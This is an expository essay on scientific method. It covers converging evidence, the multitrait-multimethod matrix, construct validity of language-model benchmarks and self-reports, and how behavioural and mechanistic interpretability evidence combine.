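A conflict shows that something is wrong, but not which method is at fault. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that experimenters can get stuck here, because they judge whether a technique is working by whether it gives the expected data. Culp, in *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, argues that this circle can be broken. Her solution, quoted in Gandenberger's *Producing a Robust Body of Data with a Single Technique*, is to use several techniques, "each of which is theory-dependent in a different way".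 This works only if the techniques mostly agree. If they don't, scientists have to change one assumption at a time, as Nanninga did with the fixative, and see which change removes the conflict. Nobody managed to do this for the CP measurements.

### Checks before relying on agreement

Before relying on an agreement, a scientist can list what each method assumes, as in the table for Kelvin. The list should include theories, borrowed constants, calibrations and sample preparation. It shows where the methods could fail together, but not whether they have. According to Ernest Rutherford, Kelvin had limited the age of the Earth on the condition that nobody discovered a new source of heat, so he knew he was assuming there wasn't one. The list is most useful for choosing which assumptions to test.

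The next check is to test the methods on a case where they should give different answers. Suppose two laboratories keep reporting the same results for the same patients. A doctor could send one laboratory a healthy person's blood and the other a sick person's, with the same patient's name on both samples. If the reports still match, the laboratories are probably basing them on something other than the blood, such as the patient's notes.

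Researchers should also test the methods on cases where the answer is known to be "no". The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that we learn that an error is absent when a procedure that would very probably have detected it finds none. Running both methods on the same blank samples shows how often they agree on a false result, which is the probability that matters most in the argument from coincidence. It takes many blanks to show that this probability is small. If no blank out of 20 tests positive by both methods, the true rate of joint errors could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If the methods would agree on a true claim 80% of the time, their agreement might have a likelihood ratio of only about 6. With no joint errors in 300 blanks, the ratio would be at least 80 at the same confidence level. The blanks must go through the whole procedure, including preparation, because a blank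 that skips a step cannot reveal a fault in it.

Finally, the scientist should fix the analysis before seeing the results, and report every planned analysis. Otherwise, as New Hampshire Public Radio puts it, she may be throwing darts at a wall and then drawing a circle around a big clump of them. Physicists sometimes go further and have a colleague add a secret number to the data. They subtract it only after they have finished looking for faults. The physicist whose apparatus read 98 would then not have known that her result was above the accepted value, so she would have had no reason to search only for faults that raised it.

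## Why measures must also differ when they should

Two tests can agree closely even if neither measures the property it is named after. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite an early example from the psychologist Edward Thorndike. In 1920 he reported that ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices correlated at 0.63, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Voice and intellect are surely not that closely linked. The raters' general impression of each teacher probably affected every rating they gave. Two raters might therefore have agreed about a teacher's intelligence only because they both liked her.

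Tests of ability have the same problem. If two tests each correlate at 0.8 with general ability and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8), even if their titles name different abilities. Two tests can also agree because they share a format, such as multiple choice, that suits some test-takers better than others.

Campbell and Fiske therefore asked for two kinds of evidence. A set of measures has convergent validity if different measures of the same property correlate strongly. It has discriminant validity if measures of different properties correlate less strongly than measures of the same property.

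### Two properties and two methods

Every test combines a property with a method, and the scores depend on both. To separate their effects, researchers need to measure at least two properties by at least two methods. They then correlate each set of scores with every other and arrange the results in a multitrait-multimethod matrix ("trait" is the psychologists' word for a property). Campbell and Fiske set four conditions:

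1. Measures of the same property by different methods correlate well above zero.
2. They correlate more strongly than measures that share neither property nor method.
3. They correlate more strongly than measures of different properties by the same method.
4. The properties are related to one another in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

Suppose researchers study sycophancy, which is a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and caution, its tendency to refuse risky requests. They measure both properties in 50 models, using multiple-choice questions and human ratings of conversations. These correlations are invented:

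| | Sycophancy, questions | Caution, questions | Sycophancy, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, questions | 0.20 | | |
| Sycophancy, conversations | 0.60 | 0.10 | |
| Caution, conversations | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

This is a success. The two measures of sycophancy correlate at 0.60, as do the two measures of caution, and every other correlation is much lower. But the same 0.60 could appear in a very different matrix:

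| What the two measures share | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Property only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Method only | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.45 |

The second matrix meets the second condition but fails the third. There, a model's score on the sycophancy questions predicts its score on the caution questions better than it predicts how sycophantic the model is in conversation, which is a method effect. Even measures that share neither property nor method correlate at 0.45, so something more general probably affects all four measures.

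If these influences are independent and simply add up, we can estimate the size of each. In the second matrix, 45% of the variation in scores is common to all four measures, 35% comes from the method (0.80 − 0.45), and only 15% comes from the property (0.60 − 0.45). In the first matrix, the property accounts for 50%.

A researcher who knows only that two sycophancy tests correlate at 0.60 can't tell which matrix she is looking at. She would expect the tests to agree whether both measure sycophancy or both track general ability, so the likelihood ratio between these explanations is close to 1. The tests of caution can separate the two explanations, because she would expect the sycophancy tests to correlate highly with them only if both track general ability. Agreement between measures therefore supports a claim about a named property only if they agree less with measures of other properties.

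### Rats, students and social intelligence

Most of the matrices Campbell and Fiske found in the psychological literature looked more like the second one. In a 1937 study of rats, hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

The George Washington Social Intelligence Test is a classic example of a test that failed because it correlated too well with measures of other abilities. Its parts included memory for names and faces, sense of humour, and recognition of mental states. In data from 1936, these three parts correlated with one another at 0.28 on average. They correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.33, with parts of an ordinary mental test that used a different kind of task. The scores were therefore no evidence that social intelligence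 was a separate ability.

A matrix can also be hard to interpret. One study tested knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts, using verbal and pictorial questions. Tests with the same subject correlated at 0.61 and 0.51, tests with the same format at 0.63 and 0.64, and tests with neither in common at 0.49 and 0.45. Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor explained 61% of the systematic variation, format 21.5% and subject 11.5%. The general factor might have been workshop experience, which would count in the tests' favour, or skill at multiple-choice tests, since both formats were multiple-choice. Campbell and Fiske concluded that nobody could tell which it was without more varied methods and less closely related subjects.

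### Fifty-six benchmarks

Developers and regulators often judge language models by benchmarks, sets of test items with a scoring rule. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models from 31 model families.

The researchers had to decide for themselves which benchmarks should agree, because developers often describe only vaguely what a benchmark measures. They took a short description of each benchmark from the paper that introduced it. If a benchmark belonged to HELM, a large existing collection, they used HELM's category where there was one. They grouped the rest by similarity, for example putting a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" together under "safety detection". This gave 17 capability benchmarks covering four concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 safety benchmarks covering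 seven, such as refusal, bias and privacy.

They then dropped eight benchmarks. On four, the best models scored barely better than the median. On the other four, the ranking seemed to depend on whether models followed formatting instructions. One of these had instructions to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two-word answers, and 47 models scored zero on all 52.

For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings instead of scores. If n models have no tied ranks, and d is the difference between a model's ranks on the two benchmarks, then

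ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

If two benchmarks rank four models identically except that the top two change places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. The main results are differences between average correlations:

| Difference in average correlation | All models | Released before October 2024 | Released later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-concept capability benchmarks minus same-concept safety benchmarks | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
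| Capability benchmarks: same concept minus different concepts (without summarization) | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Bias scores: same benchmark minus same demographic group | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| BBQ-accuracy: with reasoning benchmarks minus with other bias benchmarks | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The first row concerns convergence. Safety benchmarks assigned to the same concept often agreed weakly, and many correlations for refusal, safety detection and bias were near or below zero. Because one label can cover several properties, Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Their "unsafe behaviour" group, for instance, contains a test of sycophancy and a test of hazardous knowledge about weapons. Sycophancy itself also covers several properties. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), one sycophancy benchmark varies how forcefully a user objects to an answer,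 another counts how many objections it takes before the model gives in, and a third tests for excessive protection of the user's self-image. A model could do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on another without either benchmark being wrong.

The second row concerns discrimination. Capability benchmarks agreed well, but a reasoning benchmark agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with other reasoning benchmarks. Only summarization was clearly distinct. These benchmarks therefore can't be used to distinguish reasoning from knowledge in these models, though this doesn't show that the two are the same.

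Desai and colleagues checked this using individual answers. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers, using a measure (AUC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge improved prediction by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. For two safety benchmarks with the same concept, the improvement averaged 0.032. The formula assumes that each benchmark measures one ability, and Desai and colleagues doubt that all of them do.

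They count refusal and over-refusal as an exception, where the benchmarks do distinguish between properties. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. But a single tendency to refuse, which helps on one kind of test and hurts on the other, would also produce a negative correlation. The result shows that developers need both tests to catch both kinds of mistake, but it doesn't show that the tests measure two separate properties.

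Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which may explain much of the agreement among capability benchmarks. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main capability that standard statistical methods extract from benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size. His own method accounts for size separately, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws.

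### When format matters more than concept

The third row of the table shows the clearest method effect. If benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, scores from two different tests of gender bias should agree more than gender and race scores from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite, by a very wide margin.

They also tested whether benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal correlated more when they shared a concept or when they shared a format. They distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers that had to match a reference, and free answers scored by another language model. In a regression that included both factors, sharing a format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, and sharing a concept raised it by 0.138. When they grouped the formats into only two categories, scored by a language model or not, sharing a format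 raised the correlation by 0.526 and sharing a concept did not raise it.

The second comparison is weaker than it looks because a regression can hardly separate the effect of scoring by a language model from the effect of testing refusal. In their list, a language model scores all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The exception is still informative, because it tests refusal with multiple-choice questions. Its ranking of models was more similar to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of the other refusal benchmarks.

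*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) isolates the effect of format by comparing multiple-choice and open-ended versions of matched items in five models. On BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, the models gave safe answers 94.3% of the time in the multiple-choice format and 99.2% in the open-ended one. On sycophancy, the gap between formats was 2.9 percentage points for one model and 32.9 for another. Because the scores shift by such different amounts, switching formats could change which model looks less sycophantic.

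Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated the prompts from the scoring in five benchmarks of harmful behaviour. They scored 13 models' answers to each benchmark's prompts with all five scoring procedures. One benchmark's own procedure marked 97% of the answers to its prompts as unsafe, while the other four procedures marked between 12% and 45% of the same answers as unsafe.

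For each type of harm, they then compared the average correlation between different benchmarks for that harm with the average correlation between that harm and others within one benchmark.

| Type of harm | Same harm, different benchmark | Different harm, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
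| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The first figure was higher for only four of the ten harms, and fraud had the widest margin. Khan and Hadfield-Menell regard fraud and adult content as the more successful cases, since different benchmarks rank models similarly on them. But with margins this small, the benchmarks may mostly be measuring a general willingness to help with harmful requests. Three of the 13 models had been altered to stop them refusing, and such models would tend to rank as unsafe for almost any harm. The analysis is exploratory, and the same label may cover different things in different benchmarks.

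### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ's items describe ambiguous situations. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model with a stereotype about men might answer "John", but so might one that reasons badly.

An earlier study had found that BBQ's accuracy score correlates with reasoning, and Desai and colleagues tested this on their own data. The score's average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). A developer could improve the score by making a model reason better, without making it less biased. This matters because BBQ was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

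Desai and colleagues obtained a similar figure, 0.14, for a fairness benchmark that asks models to guess people's incomes from attributes such as age, race and education. It correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, and its correlation with knowledge was negative. A model that knows more about real inequality may give answers that differ more between groups, and so get a worse score. This second result is less secure because they chose the benchmark after seeing its correlations with knowledge in the same data.

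### What 25 models report about themselves

Researchers also give language models personality questionnaires. Earlier studies found that the answers predict behaviour poorly, but those studies used questionnaires written for people, which might ask about the wrong things. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about known habits of language models. One item is "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, in a new conversation each time.

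The answers were very consistent. Contreras used factor analysis, which looks for groups of items whose answers vary together, and found five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The groups were almost the same in both halves of the runs.

Contreras compared these self-descriptions with behaviour by giving each model 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300, and three language models each rated every response except those from their own developer's models. The human ratings were the main standard because language models may share biases with the models they rate.

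| Property | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. The raters' inconsistency can't explain a figure this low, since Contreras estimates that it would still have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The most telling case is guardedness, where people and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were cautious, but the models' descriptions of their own caution did not predict those ratings. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but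 people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

People also judge themselves imperfectly. Campbell and Fiske analysed ratings of 124 psychology students who had lived with their teammates for six days. On five representative traits, the students' ratings of themselves correlated with their teammates' ratings at 0.30 on average, still well above the models' 0.09.

A researcher who checked the questionnaire's measure of responsiveness only against model judges would have found a correlation of 0.53 and probably called it valid. Its correlation with human ratings was just 0.18. The difference between the two correlations is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive.

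The study has only 25 models, some of them closely related, and confirming a true correlation of 0.40, the figure for verbosity, would take about 50. The gap may also come partly from the questionnaire's format. On some items, models rated a statement about themselves, and on others they chose what they would do in a described situation. The two kinds of item were meant to measure the same properties, but the resulting rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. The models were therefore consistent largely within one format, which Campbell and Fiske would call reliability rather than validity.

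### Choosing what a measure should differ from

Researchers can never show that a measure differs from measures of every other property, so the most useful comparisons are with the properties most likely to explain the scores. Campbell and Fiske pointed out that a test of social poise would probably be easy to distinguish from a test of aesthetic interests, but should also differ from a test of leadership. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends starting from a theory of which capabilities should be related and which should not, then checking the benchmark data against it. Stating the theory first makes it harder to explain away a correlation that conflicts with it.

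For language models, the obvious rival explanations for a score include general ability, size, a tendency to refuse, and skill with a particular format. Finding that a test of honesty differs from a test of arithmetic, for example, would show little. Comparing it with a test of general knowledge would be much more useful, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it is no more honest. HELM already classes TruthfulQA, which tests whether models answer questions truthfully, as a test of knowledge.

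## What evidence from different levels of analysis adds

Two tests of sycophancy can agree or disagree because each gives a score for the same property. But a study of a model's answers and a study of its internal activity often have no common result to agree on. One team might find that a model adds two-digit numbers correctly, and another might find that some of its layers matter more than others in doing this. The two findings are compatible, but neither confirms the other. To use them together, researchers need a premise that connects them.

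### Addition by a till and by a network

The neuroscientist David Marr, in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of a 1982 book on vision, explained his three levels of analysis with the example of a supermarket till. The computational level concerns what the till does and why. The till adds because addition fits our rules for combining prices. For instance, buying nothing should cost nothing, and the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill. The algorithmic level concerns how the till represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from right to left and carrying. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure, which might be cogs or transistors. Very different physical systems, such as a till and a child adding on paper, can follow the same procedure.

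In *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) argue that many commentators leave out the question of why a device computes what it does. Answering that question requires looking outside the device. For example, one network in the brain turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position, which amounts to mathematical integration. Recordings can show that the network integrates, but explaining why integration is useful there also requires knowing that the distance an eye turns is the integral of its velocity.

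*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies Marr's levels to language models, with the network's weights and units as the implementation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes how GPT-J, a language model released in 2021, adds. On this account, the model represents a number by its size and by its position on four dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. To add two numbers, it adds their angles on each dial. Each step on the ten-position dial is 36°, so 7 is at 252° and 5 is at 180°. Their sum is 432°, a full turn plus 72°, which is the position of 2, the last digit of 12.

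| Level | Supermarket till | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Adds prices to get a bill | Predicts the text after "a + b =", which is usually the sum |
| Algorithmic | Adds decimal digits and carries | Combines positions on dials |
| Implementation | Cogs or transistors | Layers 14 to 18 build the sum's position, and layers 19 to 27 help to turn it into an answer |

Nine numbers specify a sum's size and its place on the four dials. At some layers, these nine numbers fitted the model's activity better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb, a "bag of heuristics". Both accounts are compatible with correct answers, so correct answers can't show which account is right.

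### Writing out a linking claim

A linking claim is a premise that connects a finding at one level to a finding at another, so that both bear on one hypothesis. Here is one for GPT-J, set out in full:

1. Hypothesis: GPT-J adds numbers by combining their positions on dials.
2. Internal consequence: altering the sum's position on the dials changes the answer to match.
3. Linking claim: GPT-J's wrong answers come mainly from small misreadings of the dials.
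4. Behavioural consequence: most wrong answers are off by exactly ten, in either direction.

The number ten comes from the sizes of the dials. A mistake of ten leaves the position on the 2-, 5- and 10-position dials unchanged, so the model has to misread only the largest one. A mistake of one would mean misreading all four. A model that added digits in columns and sometimes failed to carry would also make mistakes of ten, but those mistakes would always be too low and would occur only when the last digits added up to ten or more. The pattern of errors could therefore distinguish the two procedures.

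How much the pattern supports the hypothesis depends on how well supported the linking claim is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the predicted pattern has a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis and the linking claim are both true, and 0.1 otherwise. If the linking claim has probability q given the hypothesis, the likelihood ratio for finding the pattern is

[0.8q + 0.1(1 − q)] / 0.1 = 1 + 7q

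This ratio is 7.3 for a researcher who is 90% sure of the linking claim, but only 1.7 for one who is 10% sure. A doubtful linking claim also weakens evidence against the hypothesis. If q is 50% and the pattern fails to appear, the ratio is about 0.6, which hardly counts against the hypothesis because the researcher can blame the linking claim. She would do better to test that claim separately, for instance by adding noise to the dials inside the model and checking whether mistakes of ten become more common.

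Researchers sometimes rely on a linking claim without noticing. Mirror neurons fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual perform it. Some neuroscientists concluded that the watching monkey understands what the other intends. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues object in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) that no separate behavioural experiment showed the monkeys understanding anything. The conclusion depended on the linking claim that a monkey whose mirror neurons fire also understands the action, and the recordings could not test that claim.

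### Different procedures for the same task

Barn owls and gerbils can both tell in the dark whether a sound came from the left or the right. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly earlier. In the owl, signals from the two ears travel along nerve fibres that delay them by different amounts. Certain cells respond when the two signals reach them together, so which cells respond depends on where the sound came from. Krakauer and colleagues explain that gerbils solve the same problem with a different procedure and different circuits. A scientist who only watched the animals turn towards a sound would not know which procedure either was using.

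She could learn more by making the task harder. Marr observed that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm by which the brain might match the images from the two eyes, but they gave it up mainly because of experiments on what people see.

Failures can be just as informative with language models. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) cites a finding that a model could decode such a cipher but had trouble encoding with it. A procedure that shifted letters would work in both directions, so the model was probably doing something else, perhaps guessing which English words would fit. For reasons like this, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*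 (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) calls it misleading to treat mechanistic and behavioural research as rivals. Behaviour gives researchers something to explain, and patterns of failure narrow down the possible mechanisms.

Even so, very different procedures can produce the same behaviour. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a program could memorise the sum of each pair. On these problems, no test of the answers alone could distinguish it from a program that adds.

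### A chip that ran Donkey Kong

Complete access to a system's parts also has limits. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the processor in an early Atari games console. Engineers understand this chip completely: it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would reveal this process. They treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

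The chip has 3,510 transistors. Researchers removed one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two binary digits, which one game needed at that point and another did not. It would therefore be misleading to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might be tempted to do.

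Recording the transistors' activity was misleading in a different way. A few transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel the chip had displayed, much as some cells in the visual system respond to brightness, but Jonas and Kording knew from the chip's design that these transistors had no direct role in setting the brightness. Other analyses found real structure, including signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory. But no analysis came close to revealing the cycle in which the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

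The behaviour in this experiment was very crude. The simulation ran too slowly for anyone to play the games, so the data covered only the chip starting them up. Krakauer and colleagues say that an engineer who wanted to copy the machine would begin with the play, and work out what the chip has to do when the player moves the joystick or scores a point. They compare starting with the transistors to studying an ostrich feather in the hope of discovering flight. Jonas and Kording also partly blame the choice of behaviour, and think removing transistors might have told them more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. The research on GPT-J had this advantage, since every prompt was an addition problem and the computational level was clear from the start.

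### Two kinds of evidence for a cause

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally takes both evidence that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence of a mechanism that connects them. A correlation may be due to something that affects both the supposed cause and the effect, and finding a mechanism makes this less likely. But other mechanisms may cancel out or even reverse the effect of the one found, so scientists also need evidence of the overall effect.

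A standard example is childbed fever. In 1846 about 11% of mothers died in a Vienna clinic staffed by doctors and medical students, compared with about 3% in a neighbouring clinic staffed by midwives. Ignaz Semmelweis suspected that the students were carrying something from the corpses they dissected, and in 1847 he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution. The next year about 1.3% of mothers died in each clinic. This was striking evidence that handwashing made a difference, yet many doctors rejected his explanation, partly because nobody could say how traces of a corpse would cause the disease. Most accepted it only after germ theory supplied a mechanism.

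Heart drugs provide the opposite example, because their mechanism seemed clear but more patients died on them than on a placebo. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a warning sign of sudden death, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. In a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

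The main objection to the thesis is that strong evidence of a difference can be enough. Doctors didn't accept Semmelweis's evidence about childbed fever in 1848, but arguably they should have. Surgeons knew that ether made patients unconscious long before anyone had a good account of how. Defenders of the thesis reply that scientists need evidence only that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. This saves the thesis but weakens it considerably, because a large, well-run trial that rules out chance and bias is already evidence that some mechanism exists.

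The objection is especially strong for language models. Researchers can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of the prompt at random. If the answers reliably change with that sentence, researchers know it has an effect, even if they don't know the mechanism. Evidence about the mechanism is more useful for predicting whether the effect will hold for untested prompts.

### Changing a part and changing the whole

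Carl Craver describes how scientists show that a part belongs to a mechanism. They can change the part and observe the whole, for example by damaging a rat's hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and testing whether the rat can still find its way through a maze. They can also have the whole animal do something and observe the part. When they record from the hippocampus while a rat explores, they find cells that fire only when the rat is in particular places. Craver counts a part as a component of the mechanism when experiments in both directions succeed.

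The till shows why one direction is not enough. Cutting off its power stops it adding, but the power supply is not part of how it adds, because it does much the same thing whichever prices the cashier enters. A light that flashed in a different pattern for each sum would not be part of how the till adds either, because breaking it would not affect the bill.

Some philosophers object that nobody can change a whole without changing its parts, since a rat's navigation consists of what its parts do together. In practice, experimenters can find out which parts respond just by changing the input, such as the maze.

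Craver's levels are also different from Marr's. Bechtel and Shagrir point out that a whole and its parts are at different levels of organisation, while Marr's levels are different ways of analysing one system. An adding circuit is part of a till, but we can still ask what the circuit computes, by what procedure and with which components. Experiments of Craver's kind can therefore show that a part is involved without showing what it computes. Jonas and Kording worked in both directions, removing transistors and recording from them as the games started, but still could not tell what the transistors were for.

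### Believing and accepting

These questions are now central to a dispute about whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that internal methods are too fragile to settle the dispute unless researchers also study behaviour across many contexts. They criticise an approach that starts with a list of conditions for having, say, a belief. One such list requires that beliefs are mostly true, fit together, occur across many subjects and guide what the system does. Researchers then look for an internal state that meets the conditions, often using a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activity.

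Their main objection is that a model might accept a statement without believing it. To accept something is to treat it as good enough to act on. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when she speaks in court, but not believe it when she decides whether to lend him money. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, occur across many subjects and have to be fairly coherent, so a state that meets the conditions for belief could easily be an acceptance. A successful probe is about equally probable whether the model believes the statement or only accepts it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the result hardly helps to decide between the two.

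Philosophers usually distinguish beliefs, which respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, from acceptances, which depend on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede conclude that to tell them apart, researchers have to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the model treats as true. They doubt that current probes are fine-grained enough to help, and say that even designing the right data for a probe would be a research project.

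When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find signs that it has settled on a last word, such as "hat", before it writes the line. But an alternative like "cat" also continues to influence the line. The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this as a sign that the model lacks the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out one plan while keeping another available, and that looking at the internal representation in isolation cannot rule out that the model is doing the same.

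Friedman and Duede propose instead to treat a model as a participant in conversations, and to vary its instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and the length of the prior conversation. In one experiment they cite, Jiayi Geng and colleagues asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated a question or read about it, their stated views often changed, and their choices changed too. Friedman and Duede say that these changes matter for safety whether or not the models believe anything. That seems right, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the models had changed their beliefs or only what they accepted.

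Deciding which contexts to study may also be hard. Friedman and Duede take their emphasis on environment from Krakauer and colleagues, who want neuroscientists to study natural behaviour. In *But What Behavior?*, Froemke (2026) doubts that rodents or humans have a definable natural behaviour, because they adapt to so many surroundings. People use language models for an even wider range of tasks, so no list of contexts is likely to be complete. Friedman and Duede accept that a result from one context may not hold in another, and regard slow progress as appropriate caution.

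### The case for internal evidence

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that evidence from inside models is beginning to rule out memorisation as an explanation of their abilities, a possibility that behavioural evidence leaves open. Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that seems intelligent only because it has memorised a huge table of inputs and replies. Sceptics suggest that language models do something similar with statistics about which words follow which. In grokking, however, a network at first seems only to memorise its training examples, then suddenly becomes good at new ones. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as one would expect if it had replaced a long list with a short rule.

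Their most detailed example is a feature (a pattern of internal activity) that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It became active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and for descriptions of it in several languages. Its activity was strongest only for the Golden Gate, which suggests that it was not a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

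These experiments go in both of Craver's directions, and together they are good evidence that the feature helps produce what the model writes about the bridge. The intervention is less informative about ordinary use, because it raises the feature to ten times its maximum, which never happens in ordinary use. Krakauer and colleagues similarly warn about laboratory tasks that produce brain activity no animal would have in the wild.

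Beckmann and Queloz go further and say that the model has a kind of conceptual understanding. Their conclusion depends on a linking claim from philosophy that understanding something means grasping how its aspects are connected. A feature that unites many descriptions of one bridge fits that definition well. But someone who thinks understanding also requires consciousness, for example, could accept every experimental result and still reject the conclusion.

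Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a system needs internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act in order to have beliefs and desires. They think the evidence for representations is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes of its internal activity classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. This alone does not show that the model represents the board, because a probe might recover the list of moves and compute the board from it. Researchers therefore altered the activity that seemed to represent a square, and the model's next move changed to fit the altered board. This is hard to explain if only the probe was representing the board.

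Friedman and Duede point out that the results still depend on the choice of concepts. Probes that classify squares by colour give very different results from those that classify them relative to whose turn it is, so researchers may find the concepts they expect instead of the ones the model uses.

Goldstein and Levinstein are much less confident about dispositions to act. Small changes to a prompt can produce very different behaviour, and they call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. They are optimistic about progress because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs", but they find the present evidence inconclusive and ask for more research on how behaviour varies with prompts. Friedman and Duede agree that internal research is worth pursuing. The two sides disagree mainly about which kind of evidence will contribute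 more.

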